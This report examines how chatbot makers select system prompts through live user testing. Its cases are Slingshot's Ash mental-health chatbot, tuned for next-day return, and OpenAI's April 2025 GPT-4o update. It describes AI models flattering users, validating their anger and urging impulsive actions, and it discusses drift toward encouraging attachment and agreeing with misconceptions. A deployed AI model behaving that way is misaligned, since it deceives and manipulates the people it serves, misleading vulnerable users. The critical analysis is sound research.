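# System prompt and persona changes as a selection loop on deployed chatbots

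## System prompts, personas and selection by live testing

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, and a product built around that model. The product includes a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the maker places before the user's messages in every conversation. These instructions cover topics ranging from list formatting to copyright and self-harm. They also strongly influence the chatbot's persona, meaning the character, tone and manner it keeps across conversations.

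A system prompt is text, so the maker can rewrite it in hours. The maker can also give different versions to different groups of users, watch how they react and keep the version with the best result. In a prompt loop, the maker repeatedly changes the prompt, observes live users and keeps or drops the change. This fits the chatbot to human reactions without retraining the model.

### What the model reads

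A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are word fragments, and produces the tokens that come next. The maker's instructions are at the start of this sequence, not in a separate channel. The example code for openai-harmony, a software package published by OpenAI, puts a system message first, then a developer's message telling the model to talk like a pirate, then the user's greeting. It converts all three into one sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

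Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps work in the same way. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt opens every conversation, supplies current information, encourages certain behaviours and changes periodically. The changes do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside developers use the model. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, the one for some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison looked into the rest. Asked about a rule missing from the published text, Claude Fable 5.1 described a core prompt followed by blocks for whichever features the session has enabled, such as memory, search and file creation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement that other chats use other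 versions.

Changing a system prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Willison's archive of Claude prompts contains clear examples. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one prompt in October 2025 and a revised one in January 2026, with no new model version in between. The same weights produced different behaviour because they had different text to continue.

Changing a single line of a system prompt can matter a good deal, because the model receives it in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant. In an interview published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that some lines in the agent's prompt were right in about 90% of cases, but the model received them 100% of the time. For example, an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface suits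 a redesign but fits badly when someone wants one word replaced.

Anthropic has measured the effect of one such line. Its model Opus 4.7 was wordy, so the company added a rule to Claude Code's prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality, and the rule went live on April 16, 2026. Users were by then complaining about the agent's work, for several reasons. Engineers tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed that the rule had lowered code quality by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic withdrew the rule on April 20.

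However, prompts steer a model only loosely. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Harari (2026) audited 17,930 turns from a career-reflection chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot followed easily checked rules, such as a cap on reply length. But it praised participants in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never offered the gentle challenges its prompt asked for. Tendencies from training can evidently persist despite a direct instruction against them, so a prompt's wording is a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave with users.

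### Where behaviour can change

Training is the slowest and most expensive way to change a chatbot. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates ChatGPT. Engineers first tune a model on examples of ideal responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The candidate model then goes through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and a small test on users. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

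A prompt edit takes hours and requires little beyond the writing and whatever checks the maker chooses to run. When OpenAI had to undo a model update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began returning to the earlier model on Monday. The return took about 24 hours, even though the earlier model's weights already existed. This speed makes the prompt a convenient place for repairs. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), the writer Drew Breunig describes a new line that keeps Claude from using the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" as a "hot fix". Breunig guesses that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late.

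Personality presets are ready-made personas that users pick from a menu. ChatGPT's presets include "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The maker prepares each preset once, users can switch in seconds, and a preset affects only the users who choose it.

Users can also write instructions, which require nothing from the maker and take effect at once for that user, but rank below the maker's. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abusive language, but users cannot lift the hard safety limits.

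Unlike the other layers, memory builds up without anyone drafting it. The software stores facts from past conversations and supplies them to later ones. On Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, memory is on by default, and users can edit or delete what it holds, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026. Two people with the same model and system prompt may therefore get different answers. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) studied this by having 160 American users ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory can also make models more agreeable. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that models mirrored a user's views more only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. OpenAI has seen memory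 worsen sycophancy (putting agreement or flattery ahead of truth or the user's interests) in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

### A test in numbers

An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares a metric across the groups. Each version is an arm, and the version already in use is the incumbent. In an invented example, a maker divides 30,000 new users at random among three system prompts, the incumbent and two candidates. Candidate A adds an instruction to end every reply with a question, and candidate B adds one to write shorter replies.

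| Arm | Users | Back the next day | D1 retention | Messages per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30.0% | 12 |
| Candidate A (closing question) | 10,000 | 3,150 | 31.5% | 15 |
| Candidate B (shorter replies) | 10,000 | 2,940 | 29.4% | 11 |

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, and D1 retention is the share who return the next day. Engagement is a looser term for how much people use a product, here the number of messages they send. Random assignment makes the users in each arm similar in all other respects, including what memory has stored about them, apart from chance differences. The standard error of the difference between candidate A and the incumbent is about 0.65 percentage points, so A's lead of 1.5 points is about 2.3 standard errors. A line with no effect would produce a lead at least that large in roughly one test in a hundred.

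Based on these figures, the maker adopts candidate A. The closing questions may have drawn out what people needed, or they may have made it awkward to leave. The table would look the same either way, because retention is a proxy metric, an easily measured stand-in for what the maker cares about.

### The loop and what makes it selection

Write pₜ for the incumbent prompt in round t, c₁ to cₖ for the candidates, and s(x) for the score that prompt x earns from live users. The rule for the next round is:

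pₜ₊₁ = the x in {pₜ, c₁, …, cₖ} with the highest s(x)

The winner becomes the incumbent, a person or a program writes new candidates, and the test runs again. If no candidate beats the incumbent, the incumbent stays.

*Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues at Meta, 2026) treats prompt tuning as a mathematical problem of nearly this form. A function takes a whole system prompt and returns one number, such as a satisfaction rate, and the goal is to find a high-scoring prompt in few trials, run in batches. The method also automates the writing of candidates. A language model names a few features on which the earlier prompts differ and rates each prompt on them. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of features are worth trying, and the language model writes prompts to match. Unlike the simple rule above, the method learns from every past score, including those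 of the losing prompts. The experiments scored prompts by accuracy on fixed sets of test questions, so they show that the method searches efficiently but don't test how people would respond to the winning prompts.

Their set-up illustrates an important feature of live testing. The optimizer receives only a single score per prompt, with no record of which conversations went well or badly. A maker in that position can keep improving the score for many rounds without learning why the winning prompts won.

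Such a process is selection if prompts vary, a score ranks them, and the winner is kept as the starting point for further variation. It does not require foresight, because the score ranks candidates the same way whether they come from a careful designer, a language model or a typing error.

Makers decide whether to keep a prompt change in three ways, and only randomized testing fully supplies all three ingredients. In a randomized test, makers show each version to comparable users at the same time and use the metric to decide which to keep, or at least give it heavy weight.

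Reacting to complaints is a cruder form of selection. The maker ships a change to everyone and keeps it unless enough people object. There is no comparison group, and the feedback comes from users who choose to write in. Anthropic found early reports about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Wu's team ranks the complaints it receives and builds evaluations for them one by one. For example, users disliked it when the agent told them it was time to go to sleep. This process can remove behaviour that annoys people, but it is arguably much worse at catching behaviour that pleases them and also harms them.

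Makers also edit prompts on their own judgment, without testing the changes on users. Willison noticed that a long passage against reproducing song lyrics entered Claude's prompt within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence. Such edits introduce variation and can persist, but users don't score them, so they do not by themselves amount to selection on human reactions. They seem common. Lin and colleagues write that developers still often craft system prompts by hand, relying on intuition and limited offline evaluation (trials on stored tasks, without live users). At Claude Code, a designated owner must approve any change to the prompt, and the team runs large sets of offline evaluations, but Wu said the team lacks "complete confidence" that a given tweak improves the output.

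An outsider can compare two prompts and see that a line was removed, but often cannot tell which of these produced the edit unless the maker explains it. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 included lines against encouraging continued engagement or asking a person to keep talking, and the prompt for Fable 5.1 omits them. Breunig wanted to see the data behind the deletion but could only guess that, at best, the lines had made conversations end abruptly or, at worst, had reduced use and retention.

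### Selection for retention without intent

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka has argued that A/B testing optimizes chatbots for retention even if nobody sets out to do so. Consumer chatbots change constantly, and Paleka counted five announced updates affecting ChatGPT in October 2025 alone. Each update has effects beyond its purpose, since even a system prompt line for a rare case alters how the model processes every query. Companies try updates on a sample of users and release them to everyone only if the metrics hold up. If the deciding metrics are retention and engagement, the chatbot will accumulate changes that bring people back.

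Changes that make a chatbot more helpful would pass live testing, but so would several easier changes on Paleka's list: agreeing with users' misconceptions, suggesting a follow-up after answering the question, admitting ignorance less often so that users don't try a competitor, and tolerating or encouraging emotional attachment.

According to Paleka, if updates were random mutations, A/B testing would be an evolutionary search in which the variants that raise retention survive. Engineers write real updates for a purpose, but the side effects of those updates are closer to random mutations, and any unintended drift would come from them.

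A/B filtering can also be compared to reinforcement learning in which every reward is either 0 or 1. In the simplest version, an output that earns a 1 changes the weights to make similar outputs more likely, and an output that earns a 0 leaves them unchanged. Each step therefore makes an update only if it serves the objective. An A/B filter applies the same rule to a finished update from any source, which the company releases if retention holds up and discards if not. The rules have the same form, but Paleka rates the pressure from A/B filtering as currently low, at one bit of information per proposed update.

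Frequent updates are publicly documented, and Anthropic's length rule had a measured side effect. OpenAI has confirmed that it tests model updates on a small number of users before launch, looking at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". It considers the results of this live test alongside other evaluations.

Paleka infers that retention is the main metric because, in user-facing software, return visits are easier to measure than helpfulness and more closely tied to earnings, and because OpenAI bought the testing company Statsig in September 2025. The available evidence shows that retention matters at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that it outranks every other measure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill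 and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the rate of return had become an important measure by April 2025, and that users both preferred the version that won that month's A/B test and were more likely to come back to it daily. New Claude Code features must reach a set level of active use and retention among Anthropic's own staff before release.

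The argument can still hold after that correction, because it requires only that a change that raises the return rate is more likely to be released than one that lowers it. The main disagreement is about what a return visit means. OpenAI treats it as a sign that the user finds ChatGPT useful, which must often be true. Paleka argues that flattery and attachment can also raise the return rate, and that selecting changes by that rate alone can't distinguish them from usefulness.

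OpenAI's April 2025 test compared retrained models, so it supports the argument about live testing in general more than any claim about prompts. *SAGE* (2026) describes live testing of prompts for the mental-health chatbot Ash, whose production process compares system prompts on live users and scores them by whether users return the next day.

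## Ash, 2026: a mental-health chatbot's prompt selected for next-day return

Ash is an emotional-support chatbot that people use by text or voice on their phones. The New York company Slingshot AI released it in July 2025 after 18 months of development and trials with 50,000 early users. Investors had put $93 million into the company by then, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist*. Slingshot first presented Ash as an AI designed for therapy. The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025) reported that the company stopped marketing the app as a therapy chatbot that September, when such products were coming under scrutiny.

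Ash's general manner comes from training. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on more than 100,000 hours of anonymized mental-health transcripts and then on clinician-annotated examples. The prompt loop rewrites only the system prompt, which contains Ash's conversational strategies and safety protocols. *SAGE*, published in June 2026 by three Slingshot researchers and one from the University of Cambridge, covers eight cycles of this loop on live users.

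### From conversations to a new prompt

Each cycle starts from thousands of user conversations with the chatbot under its current prompt. A team of AI agents (language models that can open files and run code) works through them in a fixed order. An analyzer looks for patterns in what goes wrong and proposes hypotheses. An orchestrator picks the most promising ones, and investigators take one each, counting how often the pattern occurs and reading examples closely. Generators then turn the investigators' reports into complete new prompts. A run takes about 350 model turns and just over an hour, and costs $66.07 on average.

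Slingshot's agents look for behaviours in the transcripts and measure how closely each one correlates with users returning, whereas the optimizer of Lin and colleagues works from scores alone. Each candidate prompt therefore comes with a proposed reason why users do or don't return. That reason could be wrong without anyone noticing, because the live test measures only whether people come back after talking to a chatbot running the whole prompt.

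It is also unclear how much the diagnosis adds. On three benchmark tasks with known right answers, the researchers compared their agents with two simpler ways of writing candidates. In random search, a language model rewrites the best prompt so far after seeing a summary of its errors. A genetic algorithm does this too, but also combines pairs of prompts. All three methods used the same rule for keeping winners. The agents beat both alternatives on financial formulas (86.5% against 85.5% for each). They did slightly worse than random search at labelling financial terms (76.5% against 77.5%) and slightly worse than the genetic algorithm at operating everyday apps (79.2% against 79.8%). Without optimization, the model scored between 64% and 71%. On these tasks, repeated variation and selection therefore brought most of the improvement, whichever method wrote the candidates. The researchers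 argue that diagnosis matters more in open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They call SAGE the first method to bring consistent retention gains on Ash, but give no figures for the methods they used before it.

Clinical experts review each candidate prompt before it reaches users. They can approve or reject it, and in eight cycles they never edited one. Between one and three candidates passed review and went into each test, for a total of 19. If the agents wrote three candidates every cycle, the clinicians rejected five.

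The software then divides incoming users at random between the incumbent and the candidates. Each user keeps the same prompt throughout the cycle and gets a new assignment in the next. After about 48 hours, enough time to see who returns the next day, Slingshot applies two gates, one for safety violations and one for sycophancy. A version must pass both, whatever its score on the main metric. Of the versions that pass, the one with the largest gain in D1 retention over the incumbent replaces it. The winner's conversations become the material for the next run.

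### Eight cycles

The measured gains below are relative. If 30% of users came back the next day under the old prompt, a gain of 5.91% would mean that about 31.8% came back under the new one.

| Cycle | Promoted change | Measured gain in D1 retention | Chance of beating the incumbent | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial SAGE prompt | +5.91% | 0.88 | +1.63% |
| 2 | First-session depth pacing | +2.45% | 0.82 | +1.48% |
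| 3 | None (incumbent retained) | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Depth pacing and jargon ban | +1.52% | 0.63 | +1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | +5.12% | 0.98 | +2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.77% | 0.77 | +1.30% |
| 7 | Vary moves across turns | +3.09% | 0.92 | +1.91% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | +6.53% | 0.98 | +2.53% |

The chance that a new prompt is better than the incumbent depends on the measured gain divided by its standard error. In cycle 1 the gain was 5.91% and the standard error 5.00 points, a ratio of 1.18. A normal distribution has 88% of its area below that value, so the new prompt had an 88% chance of being truly better, assuming no prior opinion about it. Only cycles 5 and 8 passed the 95% threshold that experimenters commonly use. Cycle 4's winner had a 63% chance.

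The promotion rule does not require statistical significance, so it will often promote prompts that are no better than the incumbent. If a cycle tests three candidates exactly as good as the incumbent, with equal numbers of users in each arm, each of the four arms is equally likely to finish first, and a candidate will replace the incumbent three times in four. At that rate, chance alone would produce about six promotions in eight cycles, not many fewer than the actual seven, so the evidence for a real improvement has to come from the size of the gains.

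The rule is still defensible, because replacing a prompt with an equally good one doesn't reduce retention, and waiting for certainty would take many more users or many more days per change. But every promoted prompt brings its side effects, even when the change had no effect on retention.

### Correcting for the winner's curse

Multiplying the seven measured gains together (1.0591 × 1.0245 × 1.0152 and so on) gives 1.294, a cumulative rise of 29.4%. This is too high, because each candidate's measured gain is its real effect plus luck, and picking the highest of several measurements favors candidates that were lucky. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

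To correct for it, the researchers first used all 19 candidates, losers included, to estimate what a typical candidate does. The average effect came out at +1.02%, and they estimated that true effects varied around this with a standard deviation of 1.88 points. The average standard error of a single measurement was 3.05 points, so the noise was larger than the real differences between prompts. They then pulled each winner's result towards the average, and pulled noisy results further than precise ones. For cycle 1 the calculation is:

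weight on the measurement = 1.88² / (1.88² + 5.00²) = 0.124

corrected gain = 1.02 + 0.124 × (5.91 − 1.02) = 1.63%

The measurement from cycle 1 was so noisy that the correction keeps only an eighth of its distance from the average. Cycle 5 had a smaller raw gain, 5.12%, but its standard error was only 2.43 points, so it gets a weight of 0.37. Its corrected gain is 2.56%, the largest of the eight.

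Chaining the corrected gains gives a cumulative rise of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. This would raise the example's 30% return rate to about 34%. To check the result, the researchers simulated the selection process. They drew made-up effects, added noise, picked winners and measured how far the winners' scores overshot those effects. This check gave a rise of 11.1%. D1 retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the researchers rightly don't treat this as confirmation, because the app and its users were also changing.

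The corrected gain of 13.2% depends heavily on the estimated average of +1.02%. Seven promotions at that average would multiply to about 7.4%, so more than half of the gain comes from the assumption that a typical candidate is slightly better than the incumbent. That average is estimated from nineteen noisy arms and is uncertain by roughly 0.8 points either way. If it were set to zero and the rest of the method left unchanged, the cumulative gain would be about 7.7%, with an interval from just below zero to about 17%. The researchers acknowledge that their own interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the fitted average and spread as known. Next-day return most likely improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

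### Flattery at the gate, honesty in the prompt

In cycle 4 the sycophancy gate barred a candidate called "Conversational brevity". An automated pipeline had scored the messages from every arm, with these results:

| Cycle 4 arm | Safety violations | Sycophantic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.018% | 2.72% |
| Conversational brevity | 0.010% | 13.78% |
| Affirm what is | 0.025% | 2.16% |
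| Depth pacing and jargon ban (promoted) | 0.014% | 2.41% |

The barred prompt was about five times as sycophantic as the incumbent, but it had the lowest rate of safety violations, which include faulty safety plans for people at risk of suicide, unsolicited diagnoses and false claims to credentials. A gate that checked only for these violations would have let it through. The researchers call its retention result acceptable but don't give the number, so it is unknown whether the prompt would have beaten the promoted arm's +1.52% and won without the gate.

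The name "Conversational brevity" doesn't suggest flattery, and the clinicians admitted the prompt after reading it. The problem appeared only when the pipeline scored what the model wrote under it. Perhaps a short reply to an upset person has room for little besides agreement. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code also unintentionally changed something other than length, lowering code quality. "Affirm what is", which sounds more like an invitation to flatter, scored below the incumbent.

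In the next cycle, "Honest over agreeable" won by bringing more people back than the previous prompt. This was one of the two statistically secure results in the series, and after correction no other change did better. A simple theory of selection for retention would predict the opposite, since flattery is supposed to bring people back. The result is limited as evidence about flattery because *SAGE* reports the change's label but not its text, and the gates had removed the most flattering known rival a cycle earlier. People who choose a mental-health app may also want something different from people who use a general assistant. Slingshot's co-founder Neil Parikh told Tech Brew that the team had taken pains to make Ash challenge its users when necessary, so the incumbent may already have attracted people who like that.

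The published extracts from the final prompt include other directives that survived selection. One requires Ash to let the user set the emotional depth of the conversation, however many sessions they have had together. A second bans stock phrases that claim to uncover a hidden meaning, such as "Underneath that" and "The real question is". If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that the real frustration is a life out of control. A third requires Ash to drop a subject when asked, without adding one more probing question. These rules correct the trained model's habit of playing the insightful therapist. New users would understandably find that habit tiresome, and removing it was plausibly good for them as well as for retention.

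Another directive is harder to judge. When users ask for advice, Ash should give practical, concrete answers and not turn to the feelings behind the request. Slingshot AI had presented nearly the opposite behaviour as a sign of caution in slides for an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration. In the slides' example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks for advice about washing their hands while travelling. A general chatbot lists hygiene strategies, while Ash holds back and asks how the person has handled travel before. The user wants practical help with washing, but that help may reinforce the compulsion. The full prompt may contain an exception for such cases. If it doesn't, the rule that suits most users would serve this one badly, and next-day return would not reveal the problem.

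Slingshot also monitors safety during each test and automatically returns users to an earlier version if crisis handling or other issues get worse. In the promoted arms, safety violations never exceeded 0.04% of messages, and sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. These figures count faults in Ash's messages and don't measure how users fare over the following weeks, so the case that the loop helps users depends on retention being a good proxy for how they fare.

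### Is return a sign of recovery?

The researchers would prefer to optimize for a clinical measure such as the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression symptoms, but they give three reasons for using D1 retention instead. The software logs retention automatically, whereas surveys burden users and miss those who leave. People who use Ash more also tend to show greater improvement in PHQ-9 scores, so the researchers consider retention an adequate proxy. Finally, they see adoption as the main constraint at present, because an app can't help people who don't return, and no one can measure its longer-term effect on them.

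Next-day return is a convenient measure for a two-day test, but the claim about improvement needs more support and rests mainly on one study. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted Ash users into five groups by their patterns of use. The largest group was "early dropouts" (52.2%) and the smallest was "power users" (1.6%). Among 298 people who completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire at the start and after three weeks, scores fell by about half a standard deviation, and they fell more among heavier users. The pattern was the same among 23,813 users whose scores were predicted by a model, with predicted depression falling by 0.54 standard deviations among power users and 0.13 among early dropouts.

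Users chose how much to use Ash, so this dose-response pattern may not be causal. People may use Ash more because it is helping them, or people with more energy and hope may both use it more and recover faster. The larger sample also relies on a model's estimates instead of patients' reports. Even if heavy use does help, that wouldn't show that selecting prompts for next-day return helps, because the study compares people with very different habits over weeks, while the prompt loop affects whether a user who might not otherwise return opens the app the next day. A user drawn back for a second day by a livelier writing voice may not benefit as much as a committed user does over a month. Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating session counts as a primary measure of engagement because different kinds of use were associated with different outcomes, and next-day return is an even simpler measure.

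A later study gives the proxy modest support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new Ash users for four weeks. Using the app on more days predicted better sleep, more satisfaction with life and relationships, and more days out of the house, after adjusting for where each person started. Sending more messages predicted none of these. So if a maker must choose, return is a better target than long conversations. However, each measure of use explained at most about 1.2% of the remaining variation in any outcome. One extra active day was associated with 0.027 points more life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, so ten more days in a month would be associated with about a quarter of a point. The study had no control group and included only people still answering questionnaires in week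 four, half of whom had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot, and the other two have received money from it.

The pilot study by Hull and colleagues shows how users can return to a chatbot without recovering. It followed 305 users with at least moderate depression or anxiety, 48.2% of whom fell into a group the researchers call non-responders. In the two groups that were improving, more use was associated with falling depression scores, but the researchers report no such link for the non-responders. D1 retention counts a returning non-responder the same as a returning user who is benefiting. If half of the users resemble the non-responders, a gain in D1 retention could consist largely of additional visits that have little benefit.

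A user's recovery can count against a prompt. According to The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, by a consultant to Slingshot, users in the pilot tended to stop using Ash once they felt better. This affects next-day return less than it would affect monthly return, since few people recover overnight. But Slingshot's slides for the FDA committee list encouraging time off the app with other people among Ash's design principles, and a user who follows that advice and spends the next day with a friend counts as a loss in the test. A session that the user ends early still counts as a success if they return the next morning, so the loop puts no direct pressure on Ash to prolong conversations or on Slingshot to drop its policy of ending them.

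The goals behind Ash's training and its prompt also don't match. Van Swearingen and colleagues define purpose-built mental-health AI partly by training whose reward signals focus on health improvement and clinical appropriateness, in addition to or instead of use and satisfaction. They suggest that such models can support users' lives outside the app, while general-purpose models are typically geared toward engagement. But Slingshot selected Ash's prompt by a measure of use, with clinical review and the two gates as limits. If a company trains for one goal and prompts for another, a description of the training alone gives a misleading picture of what shapes the chatbot.

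The share of users who drop out early gives the adoption argument some force. If more than half leave almost at once, keeping a few more of them could matter more than any refinement for the rest. But any consumer app could make the same argument, and it offers no natural point at which to stop optimizing for retention. Ash was free at launch, and the company told Tech Brew that it planned to charge eventually, so retention will matter to its business long after adoption stops limiting clinical research.

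### Outside criticism and the missing comparison

Published criticism of Ash has mostly concerned its clinical evidence, not the prompt loop. The health news site STAT, quoted in ClearHealthCosts (2026), objected mainly that the pilot study had no control group, so nobody can tell Ash's effect from a placebo effect. Experts STAT consulted also called the safety evaluation rudimentary. The Hemingway Report makes a similar point, noting that 36.4% of the participants were taking psychiatric medication and 23.9% were in psychotherapy. This criticism also applies to the proxy argument, because if the improvement might not be due to Ash, a correlation between improvement and use can't show that additional use helps.

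Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) objects more specifically to engagement as a goal, arguing that for some conditions more use can mean more harm. The organization and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested five such apps, not including Ash, for their suitability for teenagers. People with OCD seek reassurance, and the standard treatment works by withholding it until the anxiety passes. A chatbot that reassures them at any hour strengthens the cycle, and they will come back for more. Avoidance similarly sustains social anxiety and post-traumatic stress, for example when a teenager vents to an app instead of dealing with a difficult friend. For such users, returning more often could go with worse health. A positive overall trend in a dose-response study would not rule this out, because an average over all users would hide it.

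A holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the original prompt while everyone else moves on, would have measured the cumulative gain most directly. Slingshot kept no holdout because its policy forbids leaving live users on a prompt that the team strongly believes is worse. This is a familiar ethical principle in medicine, but here the belief rests on next-day return, and in several cycles the evidence that return had improved was quite weak. Without a holdout, the researchers had to estimate the cumulative gain by multiplying the results of separate two-day comparisons, assuming that the cycles are independent. The same users may appear in several cycles, and a change that raises return in its first 48 hours may lose its effect once the novelty fades.

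A holdout would also have let Slingshot test whether the prompt changes affected users' health. It already offers new users a short questionnaire every two weeks, so it could have compared answers under the first and eighth prompts. Small differences would have been hard to detect, however. If the 1,284 people in the four-week study had been split evenly between two prompts, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The total improvement over those four weeks, from all causes, was only 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers are right that clinical outcomes are too slow and costly to use for judging each prompt change. But a single comparison after eight cycles could still have caught a large benefit or harm, and the researchers do call for evaluating the whole system.

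The researchers name two further limits. The users change over time, partly in response to the prompt, so a pattern the agents find in one cycle's conversations may not hold in the next, and gains may shrink. Nobody yet knows whether a loop like this settles down, swings back and forth or needs an occasional restart. The agents can also diagnose only what the transcripts contain, which biases them towards refining what Ash already does. The researchers think a new way of helping people would have to come from outside the loop, for instance from clinicians, who in these eight cycles only approved or refused what the agents had written.

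## ChatGPT, April 2025: a flattering update and its repair by prompt

Slingshot's sycophancy gate rejected any prompt that made the chatbot flatter users, regardless of the prompt's retention score. OpenAI had no such gate in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in a live test liked the new version, and OpenAI released it to everyone. The chatbot began praising almost anything people told it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, starting with an edit to the system prompt.

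The prompt served mainly as a quick repair for a retrained model, although one OpenAI employee also blamed it for part of the trouble.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and finished it the next day. In the April 25 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said the model was better at deciding when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics, and that "subtle changes" made it more proactive in guiding conversations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

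Users soon posted examples of the new personality. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) cited a Reddit user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which the model called genius. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman described asking for feedback on outline ideas and getting replies such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer".

In its post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI listed more serious effects, saying the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Absurd praise is easy to recognize and mock, but someone whose anger the model endorses may feel understood and so have less reason to complain.

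OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the behaviour fell short, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would probably follow later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

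### How approval entered the weights

Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the update was a new set of weights. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

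An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose that training scores each response by a weighted average, in which a share w goes to predicted user approval:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × predicted approval

An honest reply gets 0.8 on the primary score and 0.5 on approval. A flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Share given to approval (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
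|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would both pass if engineers tested them separately, because the honest reply would still score higher in each test. With both in place, the flattering reply scores higher, and reinforcement learning trains the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its signals or their weighting, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

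Lambert suggests why the thumbs data was risky. A standard reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one, but a thumbs click rates only one response. OpenAI therefore seems to have trained a model to predict the clicks, and Lambert thinks this model was probably too easy to over-optimize against. People click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or what they are rewarding. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour told a Reddit forum that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

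OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' approval before this update. Unnamed people who had worked on the model described a method called "local user preference optimization" in a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). The method used head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

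User approval therefore shaped the weights during training and then helped decide which of the finished models OpenAI would release. The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because a model trained too heavily for approval will score well on a live test that measures approval, and the test can't reveal the fault.

### The version called HH

Details of the versions in the test come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries rather than OpenAI, and are based partly on interviews with employees who spoke anonymously. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out.

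OpenAI has publicly confirmed only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The claim that they also came back to it more often comes only from four employees, and neither they nor the company has said how large HH's lead was.

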